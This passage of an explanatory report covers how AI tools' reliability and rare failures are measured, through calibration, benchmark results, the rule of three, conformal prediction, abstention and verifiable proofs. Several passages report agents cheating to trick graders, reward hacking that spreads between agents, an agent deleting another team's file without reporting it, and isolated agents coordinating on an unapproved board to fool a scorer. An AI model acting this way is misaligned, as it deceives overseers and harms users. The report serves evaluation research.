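Two further measures concern the confidence an agent states. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right. To calculate it, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps with more weight on larger groups, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The researchers take every pair of one success and one failure and calculate the share in which the agent was more confident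 about the success, which would be 0.5 if the agent were guessing.

An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time. One states 90% confidence in everything. The other says 60% when it is going to succeed and 50% when it is going to fail:

| | Always says 90% | Says 60% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
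| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The second agent's numbers are badly wrong but far more useful, because its users can hand every task marked 50% to a person and let the agent do the rest.

The Brier score in the last row is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability because it rewards both calibration and discrimination. But in this example it is higher for the agent whose confidence doesn't help anyone find its failures. Anyone who plans to have people check a tool's doubtful answers should look at discrimination separately.

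### Counting harm

None of these measures takes account of severity. For that, Rabanser and colleagues have an AI model check each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, and grade every violation as low, medium or high. These grades count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a task with several violations takes the grade of its worst one. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

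An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks or a high-severity violation in 1%. The worst violations therefore count only four times as much as the mildest, which is too narrow a range to reflect the harm of a failure such as a deleted database. In the first section, a severe error by Tool B counted 200 times as much as a minor one.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because severe violations are rare, and averaging them with other qualities would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They instead treat any fall in safety as breaking a hard constraint, so an agent can't make up for dangerous behaviour by being consistent. But the safety score is still an average over tasks, so it can also hide a rare catastrophe. Conditional value at risk (CVaR)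 avoids this by averaging only the worst fraction of runs.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

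The researchers had each agent attempt each task five times, and turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers where they could. They also had another model reword each task five ways, injected faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats the agents' tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

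Part of that contrast comes from the scales. Eight of the 15 models already have a perfect score for handling faults, so they can't improve on it. Outcome consistency counts consistent failure the same as consistent success, so a weak model can start with a high score. The least accurate model scores 0.80, close to the most accurate model's 0.85, although a user would see a big improvement in moving from a model that mostly repeats its failures to one that mostly repeats its successes.

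The more detailed findings are harder to explain away:

- Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing power varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.
- Most models coped well with technical faults, but some were sensitive to wording. Scores for rewording on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96.
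- Discrimination did not keep pace with calibration, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate model on the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page shows a similar pattern on τ-bench, with 0.73 for calibration and 0.57 for discrimination.
- Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or medium severity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common kind.

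The study is limited to two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each. An AI model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers turned off randomness, which may have made agents look steadier than they are in normal use, and they did not test deliberate attacks. Agents could also find GAIA's answers, including in copies on public websites, but the researchers closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

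The results are also dated. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models.

### Worst runs and cheating

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR directly to agents. Eight models had to download trade records from a deliberately faulty service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Each model attempted each of five tasks ten times, with different random faults. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the submitted records matched the correct ones.

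GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same mean score, 0.930 and 0.924. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.799 over its worst fifth of runs, compared with 0.720 for GPT-5. Its worst run scored 0.787, while GPT-5's scored 0. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A user might prefer GPT-5 if they can rerun a bad job, and Claude Haiku 4.5 if they can't.

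This is weak evidence about the two models, because the worst fifth is only ten runs. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 7.2, so if one of them was 0, the other nine averaged 0.80, the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's average. A single bad run could therefore account for the whole difference. Any measure of the tail has this problem because it leaves out most of the data.

Two other findings by Zhang and colleagues are more robust. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, seemed to succeed or fail at random when removing duplicates. The researchers ran the task 30 more times and read the records. The model succeeded in all 14 runs where it tried a different page number after an error, and failed in all 16 where it didn't. A failure that looks random may therefore have a cause that someone can find and fix.

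They also found that the benchmark's original scaffold did the difficult work for the models. With that scaffold, seven models submitted identical data. The original grading also gave invented records the same score as correct ones, so repeating the test would not have revealed a difference between the models, however many times it was run.

Overall accuracy can also hide cheating, since an agent that tricks the grader looks successful. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one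 run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too big to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters to a company whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes the results for each model but sells private tests to AI developers, so it has some interest in keeping them as customers.

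### The rule of three

All these tests involve at most a few hundred or a few thousand runs per model. That is enough to find failures that happen in 1% of runs, but not failures that happen once in 100,000. The calculation is short. Suppose every use has the same chance p of a severe failure and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

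p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a developer would have less than a 5% chance of seeing n clean trials in a row. To show with 95% confidence that severe failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 trials without one. If failures do turn up, the number rises:

| Severe failures seen in n trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
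|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |

If an agent had no severe violations in five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks, or 130 runs in total, the rule would give an upper bound of 2.3%. That bound is too low, because five runs of one task aren't independent. If the agent behaves the same way each time it attempts a task, there are really only 26 trials, and the bound is about 11%.

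A tool has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One that fails once in 200,000 uses, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 5.8 million uses. A tool can also pass by luck. One that fails once in 100,000 uses, which is right at the limit, has a 5% chance of passing, so a company that runs the test 14 times and reports only the best batch has about an even chance of getting a clean one.

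A large developer can afford to run a chatbot 300,000 times, but grading the answers costs more. At one minute per answer, grading would take people 5,000 hours. An AI grader is faster but misses some failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the developer needs 375,000 trials to support the same claim.

The number of trials needed depends on how much people will use the tool and how many severe failures they would tolerate. If the pharmacists who ask a million questions a day would accept ten severe failures a year, the tool could fail severely on about one in 36 million questions. Showing that it meets that limit would take roughly 110 million trials without a severe failure.

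### When direct testing runs out

The classic paper on this problem is *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. It covers critical software such as aircraft controls, where the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the software meets this target by testing one aircraft would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

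Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem in a Bayesian way. Suppose engineers know almost nothing about a system's failure rate beforehand, and it then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half, so a long run without failures gives only even odds of another run as long. If a chatbot passed 300,000 trials and was then given to the pharmacists, they would ask it another 300,000 questions in about seven hours.

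Good evidence from elsewhere can improve those odds. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds, including experience with similar systems, sound engineering practice and backup versions. They argued that all of these help, but that even together they could not justify claiming, before a system entered service, that it would fail as rarely as once in a billion hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the researchers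 would have to wait for nearly 100 deaths.

AI tools that only answer questions are easier to test than aircraft or cars, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a dangerous answer in a test hurts nobody. Developers can directly test whether a tool stays within a failure limit such as 1 in 100,000, though this is expensive. A limit of 1 in a billion would take too many tests, so they have to rely on assumptions instead.

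### Testing where failures are likely

Developers can find rare failures with fewer trials by testing difficult cases much more often than they occur in normal use. Suppose again that all of Tool B's severe errors occur on questions about doses for newborns. Those questions make up 0.2% of what the pharmacists ask, and Tool B gets 2.5% of them dangerously wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing a severe error, a developer would need to test about 60,000 ordinary questions, but only about 120 if every question concerned doses for newborns.

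As Eshra and colleagues warned, searching for failures doesn't by itself show how common they are. To calculate the failure rate in normal use, the developer multiplies the failure rate in each category by that category's share of use and adds the results. For Tool B, this gives 0.002 × 0.025, or 1 in 20,000.

Testing hard cases takes far fewer trials only when the developer knows where the failures are, and it is a poor way to show that no other weaknesses exist. If 120 questions about newborns produce no severe error, the developer has learned nothing about the other 99.8% of questions. Ruling out a severe error rate of 1 in 20,000 among those questions would still take about 60,000 trials.

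### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach estimates how likely each question is to get a harmful answer. A language model usually produces its answers partly at random, so a question that got a harmless answer in a test could get a harmful one another time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each question in a fairly small test. They then apply extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare extremes such as record floods, to the highest chances to predict how high the chances will go when people ask many more questions.

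Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a 0.001% chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 0.01% chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million questions will have a 1% chance, which the developer can predict without having seen any harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. They could predict these behaviours across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had started with. At that upper limit, they could use a test of 10,000 questions to forecast behaviour across ten million.

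The forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that future users will ask similar questions. A failure that only one strange phrase can trigger doesn't fit the pattern, because testing with ordinary questions gives no hint that it exists. Schwarzer and Niekum's example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million could be of this kind. The developer also has to name the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method works best for known dangers and will probably miss failures nobody had thought of.

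### Watching after release

Monitoring avoids having to guess what people will ask, and it provides far more trials than any laboratory. But many failures go unnoticed. If users notice and report one severe error in 100, 30 million uses without a report provide only as much evidence of safety as 300,000 perfectly graded trials without a severe error.

Reports are even harder to interpret when nobody knows the number of uses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. An AI model rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Another 17.1% described harm that took real effort to recover from. The complaints are unverified, and people are probably more likely to write about a deleted database than a small annoyance.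 The 3.4% is a share of complaints, and the share of uses that end in severe harm must be far lower. Developers can still use a collection like this to find kinds of failure they should test for.

Monitoring depends on some harm occurring, and releasing a tool in stages limits that harm. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can help set the size of each stage. After 300,000 uses without a severe failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of a severe failure is about 9% in the next 30,000 uses and 77% in the next million. A company that expands gradually will therefore usually see the first severe failure while the tool has fewer users.

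### What breaks the bound

The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble the test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why a measured failure rate is only a proxy for the real one. Nobody can fully describe the inputs a system will meet in a complex setting, and failures aren't spread evenly among them, so the measured rate depends on which inputs the testers choose. If a children's hospital adopts Tool B and questions about newborns rise from 0.2% to 2% of the total, the rate of severe errors rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, even though the tool hasn't changed. Burton recommends supporting test results with other evidence, such as an understanding of what causes the errors and proof that safeguards catch them.

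Updates undermine the bound more directly, because the 300,000 clean trials were run on the old version. A new version needs its own 300,000 trials unless there is good reason to think the change couldn't affect severe failures. Without such a reason, a company that updates its model every month would have to run that many trials every month. Fixing a fault creates the same problem, because the repair might cause a new fault.

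Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a developer reaches 300,000 trials by writing 3,000 questions and rewording each one 100 times. A rough formula for the number of independent trials this is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of versions of each question and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, the 300,000 trials are worth about 5,900, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

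Rare failures can become much more common when agents work together, because one agent's failure can cause others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents that saw it also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

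A developer who tested these agents one at a time would conclude that they hardly ever cheat. Testing them together is more realistic but gives far fewer independent trials, because one agent's early cheating can spread through much of a network. Faisal describes a similar case outside such experiments, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. To apply the rule of three to a group like this, a developer has to count each run of the whole group as one trial. For groups of 256, showing that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 ends in disaster would take about 77 million agents.

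## Can each single answer be guaranteed?

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is of little use to a pharmacist with a question about one newborn. The rate is an average over all the questions the developer tested, and the tool may usually get her kind of question wrong. A promise about the average error rate over all queries is called a marginal guarantee. She would rather have a per-query guarantee, which limits the chance of a wrong answer to, say, 1% for each question she might ask.

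Because she has already chosen the question, the "chance" in a per-query guarantee has to come from something else, such as the randomness in how a model writes its answers or in which examples the developer happened to use for testing. This makes the guarantee very hard to keep. The most developed attempt starts from a statistical method called conformal prediction.

### How conformal prediction works

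Conformal prediction turns almost any model into one that returns a set of answers, with a chosen probability that the right one is in the set. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, describe the standard version, which goes like this for a target of 90%:

1. The developer chooses a score for how badly an answer fits a question. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
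2. The developer takes n questions with known answers, which the model has not trained on, and scores the right answer to each.
3. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th score.
4. For a new question, the tool returns every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.85, so the tool returns every answer with a probability of at least 15%. The pharmacist asks which of four antibiotics suits a patient, and the model gives them probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. She sees the first two. If the model had given one of them 97%, she would have seen only that one. A large set suggests that the model is uncertain, though she still has to choose from it.

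The method meets its target even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though a bad model produces larger sets. The new question and the 99 examples can be ranked together by the scores of their right answers. If the new question comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, its right answer falls within the cutoff and the tool returns it. This argument, like the testing bounds in the previous section, fails if users start asking different kinds of questions.

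A language model can't score every possible answer to an open question, so the developer has it write several and keeps those that pass the cutoff. The promise then becomes that at least one answer in the set is right. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, point out that no cutoff can help when all the sampled answers are wrong. They use the held-out questions to estimate how often this happens, which sets a floor on the achievable risk:

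lowest achievable risk = questions with no right answer among the samples ÷ (n + 1)

If a developer samples 20 answers to each of 999 questions and finds no correct answer for 150 of them, the lowest failure rate the developer can promise is 15%. The developer can't promise 90% success without drawing more samples or using a better model. A set of answers with one right and five wrong also counts as a success, which doesn't help a user who can't tell them apart.

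### What the average can hide

Statisticians call a per-query guarantee conditional, because it holds given the query. In the table, X is the query, Y is the right answer and C(X) is the set that the tool returns:

| | Marginal guarantee | Conditional guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 90% | P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 90%, for every x |
| Meaning | Averaged over all queries, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time | For each particular query, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer |

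A tool can meet the first and fail the second badly. Say that its sets contain the right answer for 98% of queries among the easy nine tenths, and for only 18% among the rest:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%

Over 10,000 queries, the tool misses the right answer 1,000 times, and 820 of those misses are on the 1,000 hard queries. The 90% guarantee holds, but a pharmacist with a hard question has an 18% chance of seeing the right answer. The chance can be even lower for small groups of queries. Questions about doses for newborns were 0.2% of what Tool B's users asked, so a 99.8% guarantee could hold for a tool that never returned the right dose for a newborn.

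A single cutoff tends to be too loose for easy questions and too strict for hard ones. In a simulation by Ye and colleagues with a target of 90%, the standard method reached 90.2% overall but only 57.4% in the hardest of ten groups. With a real model and trivia questions, it hit a target of 80% exactly overall but reached only 65.1% in the worse of two groups.

### Why no method can promise this for every query

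Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, no useful method can give the full conditional guarantee of coverage at every individual input. This includes any modified version of conformal prediction. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from this result. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), any method that gave this guarantee "must produce a trivial prediction set", meaning one too large to be useful. The result applies when queries vary so finely that the same one practically never comes up twice.

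For example, the pharmacist might ask about a baby who weighs 3.127 kg and has an unusual combination of conditions. None of the developer's examples matches this baby exactly. The right dose could be 5 mg, but the examples fit equally well if babies exactly like this one are a strange exception and need 50 mg. The tool has the same examples in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both. To meet the guarantee in either case, it has to include 5 mg at least 90% of the time and also include 50 mg at least 90% of the time. The same goes for every other dose. One absurd but valid way to meet the guarantee is to return every possible dose 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

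Pharmacists don't reason like this, because they assume that similar babies need similar doses. That assumption about the data is usually a good one. Anyone who makes the same kind of assumption about an AI tool can count evidence from similar questions, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the assumption. The assumption is riskier for an AI tool's errors than for babies' doses because, as Dreyfuss and Raux found, questions that look equally easy to people may not be equally easy for a chatbot.

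The impossibility result also doesn't apply to a question that thousands of people ask in the same words. A developer could ask the tool that question 300 times and, if every answer were right, conclude by the rule of three that the tool gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. But the developer would need to know the right answer to grade the test, and could just give users that answer.

### Guarantees for groups of queries

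Barber and colleagues then looked for weaker guarantees that are still possible. One is to protect every group of queries above a certain size, without specifying the groups. If a tool's sets miss the right answer for at most 1% of all queries, no group that makes up at least a tenth of them can have a miss rate above 10%. This approach is simple, but a stricter average means larger sets for everyone. Newborns make up 0.2% of queries, so limiting their miss rate to 10% this way would require an overall miss rate of at most 0.02%.

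An easier approach is to name the groups that matter and give each one its own cutoff. Each group then needs at least 9 examples of its own for a target of 90%, 999 for 99.9%, and 99,999 to limit misses to 1 in 100,000. A developer would have to collect about 500,000 questions from ordinary use to get 999 about newborns. Writing those 999 questions is faster, but they may not resemble the ones pharmacists really ask.

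The number of groups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million. With enough facts, each patient is the only member of their group, and the impossibility result applies again.

Ye and colleagues' own method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), avoids splitting the data into separate groups. It replaces the single cutoff with one that changes with features of the query, such as how poorly a separate checking model rates the first few sampled answers. Hard questions get a looser cutoff and keep more candidates, while easy ones get a stricter cutoff. A second version of CFC adds a safety margin for the luck of the draw in the held-out examples. The table gives the share of queries for which the set contained a right answer, first overall and then in the worst group:

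| Test | Target | Single cutoff | CFC | CFC with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | 90% | 90.2% / 57.4% | 90.3% / 88.7% | 90.8% / 89.1% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 95.1% / 79.9% | 94.8% / 88.5% | 95.2% / 88.8% |
| Trivia | 80% | 80.0% / 65.1% | 76.2% / 65.4% | 80.1% / 76.3% |

The improvement is largest in the simulation, where the researchers had an exact measure of each question's difficulty. On real questions they had to estimate it, and the worst group stayed below the target even with the margin. On the mathematics questions, CFC also cut the average size of the sets from 4.7 answers to 2.4.

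Plain CFC missed its overall target on the trivia questions by nearly four points, probably because, in the tests on real questions, the researchers shortened its sets after finding the best acceptable answer. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the shortened sets. It is also unclear how much the formal guarantee contributes, because a simpler method that learned a variable cutoff without a formal correction did as well as CFC with the margin in the worst trivia group and almost as well in the worst mathematics group. Most of the benefit in those groups seems to come from letting the cutoff vary. The paper describes the version with the margin as having a conditional guarantee, but the theorem is conditional on the held-out examples and still averages over queries.

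A group guarantee is useful when the developer knows which features matter. If severe errors depend on a feature the developer didn't think to include, such as whether the user gave a weight in pounds or kilograms, the group guarantee averages over it, as the marginal guarantee did.

### Declining to answer

A tool can also lower its error rate by abstaining, which means declining to answer or handing the question to a person. For example, a tool might answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. If it instead declines the 200 it is least confident about, and those include 80 of the errors, its error rate on the questions it still answers falls from 10% to 2.5%. But it also declines 120 questions that it would have answered correctly. If its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, declining 200 questions removes about 20 errors and 180 correct answers, and the error rate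 stays at about 10%.

Some guarantees are easy to misread because a system that gives no answer counts as making no errors. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) describes systems that follow a conversation and predict whether a speaker's emotion is about to change. Each system can make a prediction or wait. The researchers set a confidence cutoff to keep the expected share of wrong predictions per conversation below a chosen target. A conversation in which the system makes no predictions counts as having no errors.

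The average risk was within the target in all 12 combinations of two models, two sets of conversations and three targets. These are the results for a target of 10%, where MELD is a collection of scenes from the television series *Friends* and DailyDialog is a collection of everyday written conversations:

| Conversations | Model | Average risk | Risk in conversations with a prediction | Share of predictions made |
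|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | GRU-MH | 8.6% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| DailyDialog | PsyDyn | 7.4% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| MELD | GRU-MH | 7.7% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| MELD | PsyDyn | 6.0% | 15.0% | 4.9% |

In the third row, the system was wrong more than half the time when it made a prediction, and it met its target because it rarely made one. Dividing 7.7% by 57.0% suggests that it made a prediction in only about one conversation in seven, and the other six each counted as a perfect score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the higher figure as "what a user should expect the next time the system actually says something".

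The third row is an extreme case based on very little data, since only 68 conversations from MELD could be used to set and test the cutoff. The gap was much smaller with the other model. But in every case, abstaining meant missing many more emotional changes. On DailyDialog, the GRU-MH model caught 66% of them before the researchers applied the cutoff and 6% afterwards. That might be acceptable for a system that suggests topics to a tutor, but hardly for one meant to notice a caller in distress.

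A developer can instead try to limit the error rate among the answers a tool actually gives. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an earlier method, which accepts as many answers as the held-out data seem to allow, exceeds its own limit. Keeping to the limit is hardest when the tool answers few questions. If a method lets through one error too many per 1,000 questions asked, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points when the tool answers all of them, but by 5 points when it answers only 20. Wang and colleagues' method adds a safety margin, and declines every question when it can't establish that the margin is large enough. Their guarantee is an average over all the questions the tool answers, so it doesn't cover any single answer.

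Any scheme for declining to answer also depends on how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and even some leading models do this poorly. Wen and colleagues asked two language models for predictions and their confidence in each. Declining the least confident cases improved the results of the smaller model, Mistral 7B, in all six comparisons but worsened those of the larger one, Qwen3 14B, in all six, even though a standard correction had improved the calibration of both.

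Developers can train a model to judge better which questions it can answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it or pass it to a stronger system. With the best method, which rewarded each correct decision, one model decided correctly on 87.8% of mathematics problems and was no worse at solving them. The crudest method, which showed the same model the correct decisions, destroyed most of its ability to solve the problems. But Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a model could correctly decide to answer a problem and still give the user a wrong answer.

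### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer when they should have declined. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate and defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

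The rate therefore leaves out every question the model got right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers, not 59. These were the rates in autumn 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |

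Some of the models that guess most also know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. At least one model has a hallucination rate higher than 59%. The firm publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

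By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, it gives about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely true for drug doses but may not be for pub quizzes. Gemini 4 Argon takes the trade further. Its net score is below the top three, which implies that it gets at most about half the questions right and must leave about half without a full answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that Google had given only selected customers access by late October, so users had little chance to choose either model at first.

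Average accuracy gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess. A wrong answer and a refusal both count as zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones removes that incentive when a guess is more likely to be wrong than right, but the resulting score still doesn't reflect how severe each error is.

Readers also need to check what a quoted hallucination rate measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on an earlier version of its test, down from 92% for the model's predecessor. These figures are too far apart to be measures of the same thing. A rate calculated over all answers, or on easier questions, would be far lower than one calculated only over the questions a model failed to answer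 correctly.

### Answers that come with a proof

All these methods judge an answer by how the tool did on other questions. A single answer can be guaranteed when it comes with evidence that someone can check directly. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them, no matter how often the tool that found them is wrong.

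Mathematicians can get the same assurance for whole proofs with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If an AI model produces a hundred faulty proofs before a good one, Lean will reject the faulty ones. The user doesn't have to trust the model, only Lean's core, which is small enough for experts to examine closely.

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum turned this idea into a general method for training what they call self-proving models. Such a model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier, a separate and trusted program, that the answer is correct. In some cases the verifier asks a series of questions, partly at random, that a model defending a wrong answer is very unlikely to survive. One of their test problems was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and a model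 can prove it by adding that

212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53

The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it must divide 53 and can't be larger than 53. These checks prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, regardless of how accurate the model is on other pairs.

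Self-proving models combine an average guarantee with one that covers every query. Training can improve how often, on average, the model produces a convincing proof. For any query and any model, even a deceptive one, the verifier will reject a wrong answer except with a tiny probability. When the model fails, users get no valid proof, so the guarantee still leaves some questions unanswered.

A proof also guarantees only the statement it proves. Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list of patients by age and requires a proof that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer should also have required the output to contain all the patients. Specifying exactly what a program should do is manageable for sorting but much harder for a hospital's scheduling software.

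For most medical, legal and everyday advice, nobody can define a correct answer in a form that a program could check. Whether a patient should take a drug depends on facts about her body that no verifier has, on studies that disagree, and on how much she minds the side effects. Sometimes only the outcome shows whether the advice was good, and often even that doesn't, because she might have recovered anyway. Lawyers can disagree about whether a precedent supports an argument until a judge decides. A second AI model can grade such advice, but it can also be wrong, and someone has to measure its average error rate.

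Programs can still check parts of an answer. One can confirm that a cited case exists, though not that it supports the argument, and another can redo the arithmetic in a dose calculation. A pharmacy could also block any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight. Whenever the limit was correct and the weight was entered correctly, this would prevent a large overdose, the kind of error that made Tool B dangerous. It wouldn't show that a dose under the limit was right.

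## What level of failure do regulators and courts accept?

Regulators have seldom set a maximum failure rate for AI tools. Most laws require developers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" or "reasonable" level, and developers have to work out what that means. Numerical limits are common only in older fields such as aviation and industrial control, where engineers combine them with other rules.

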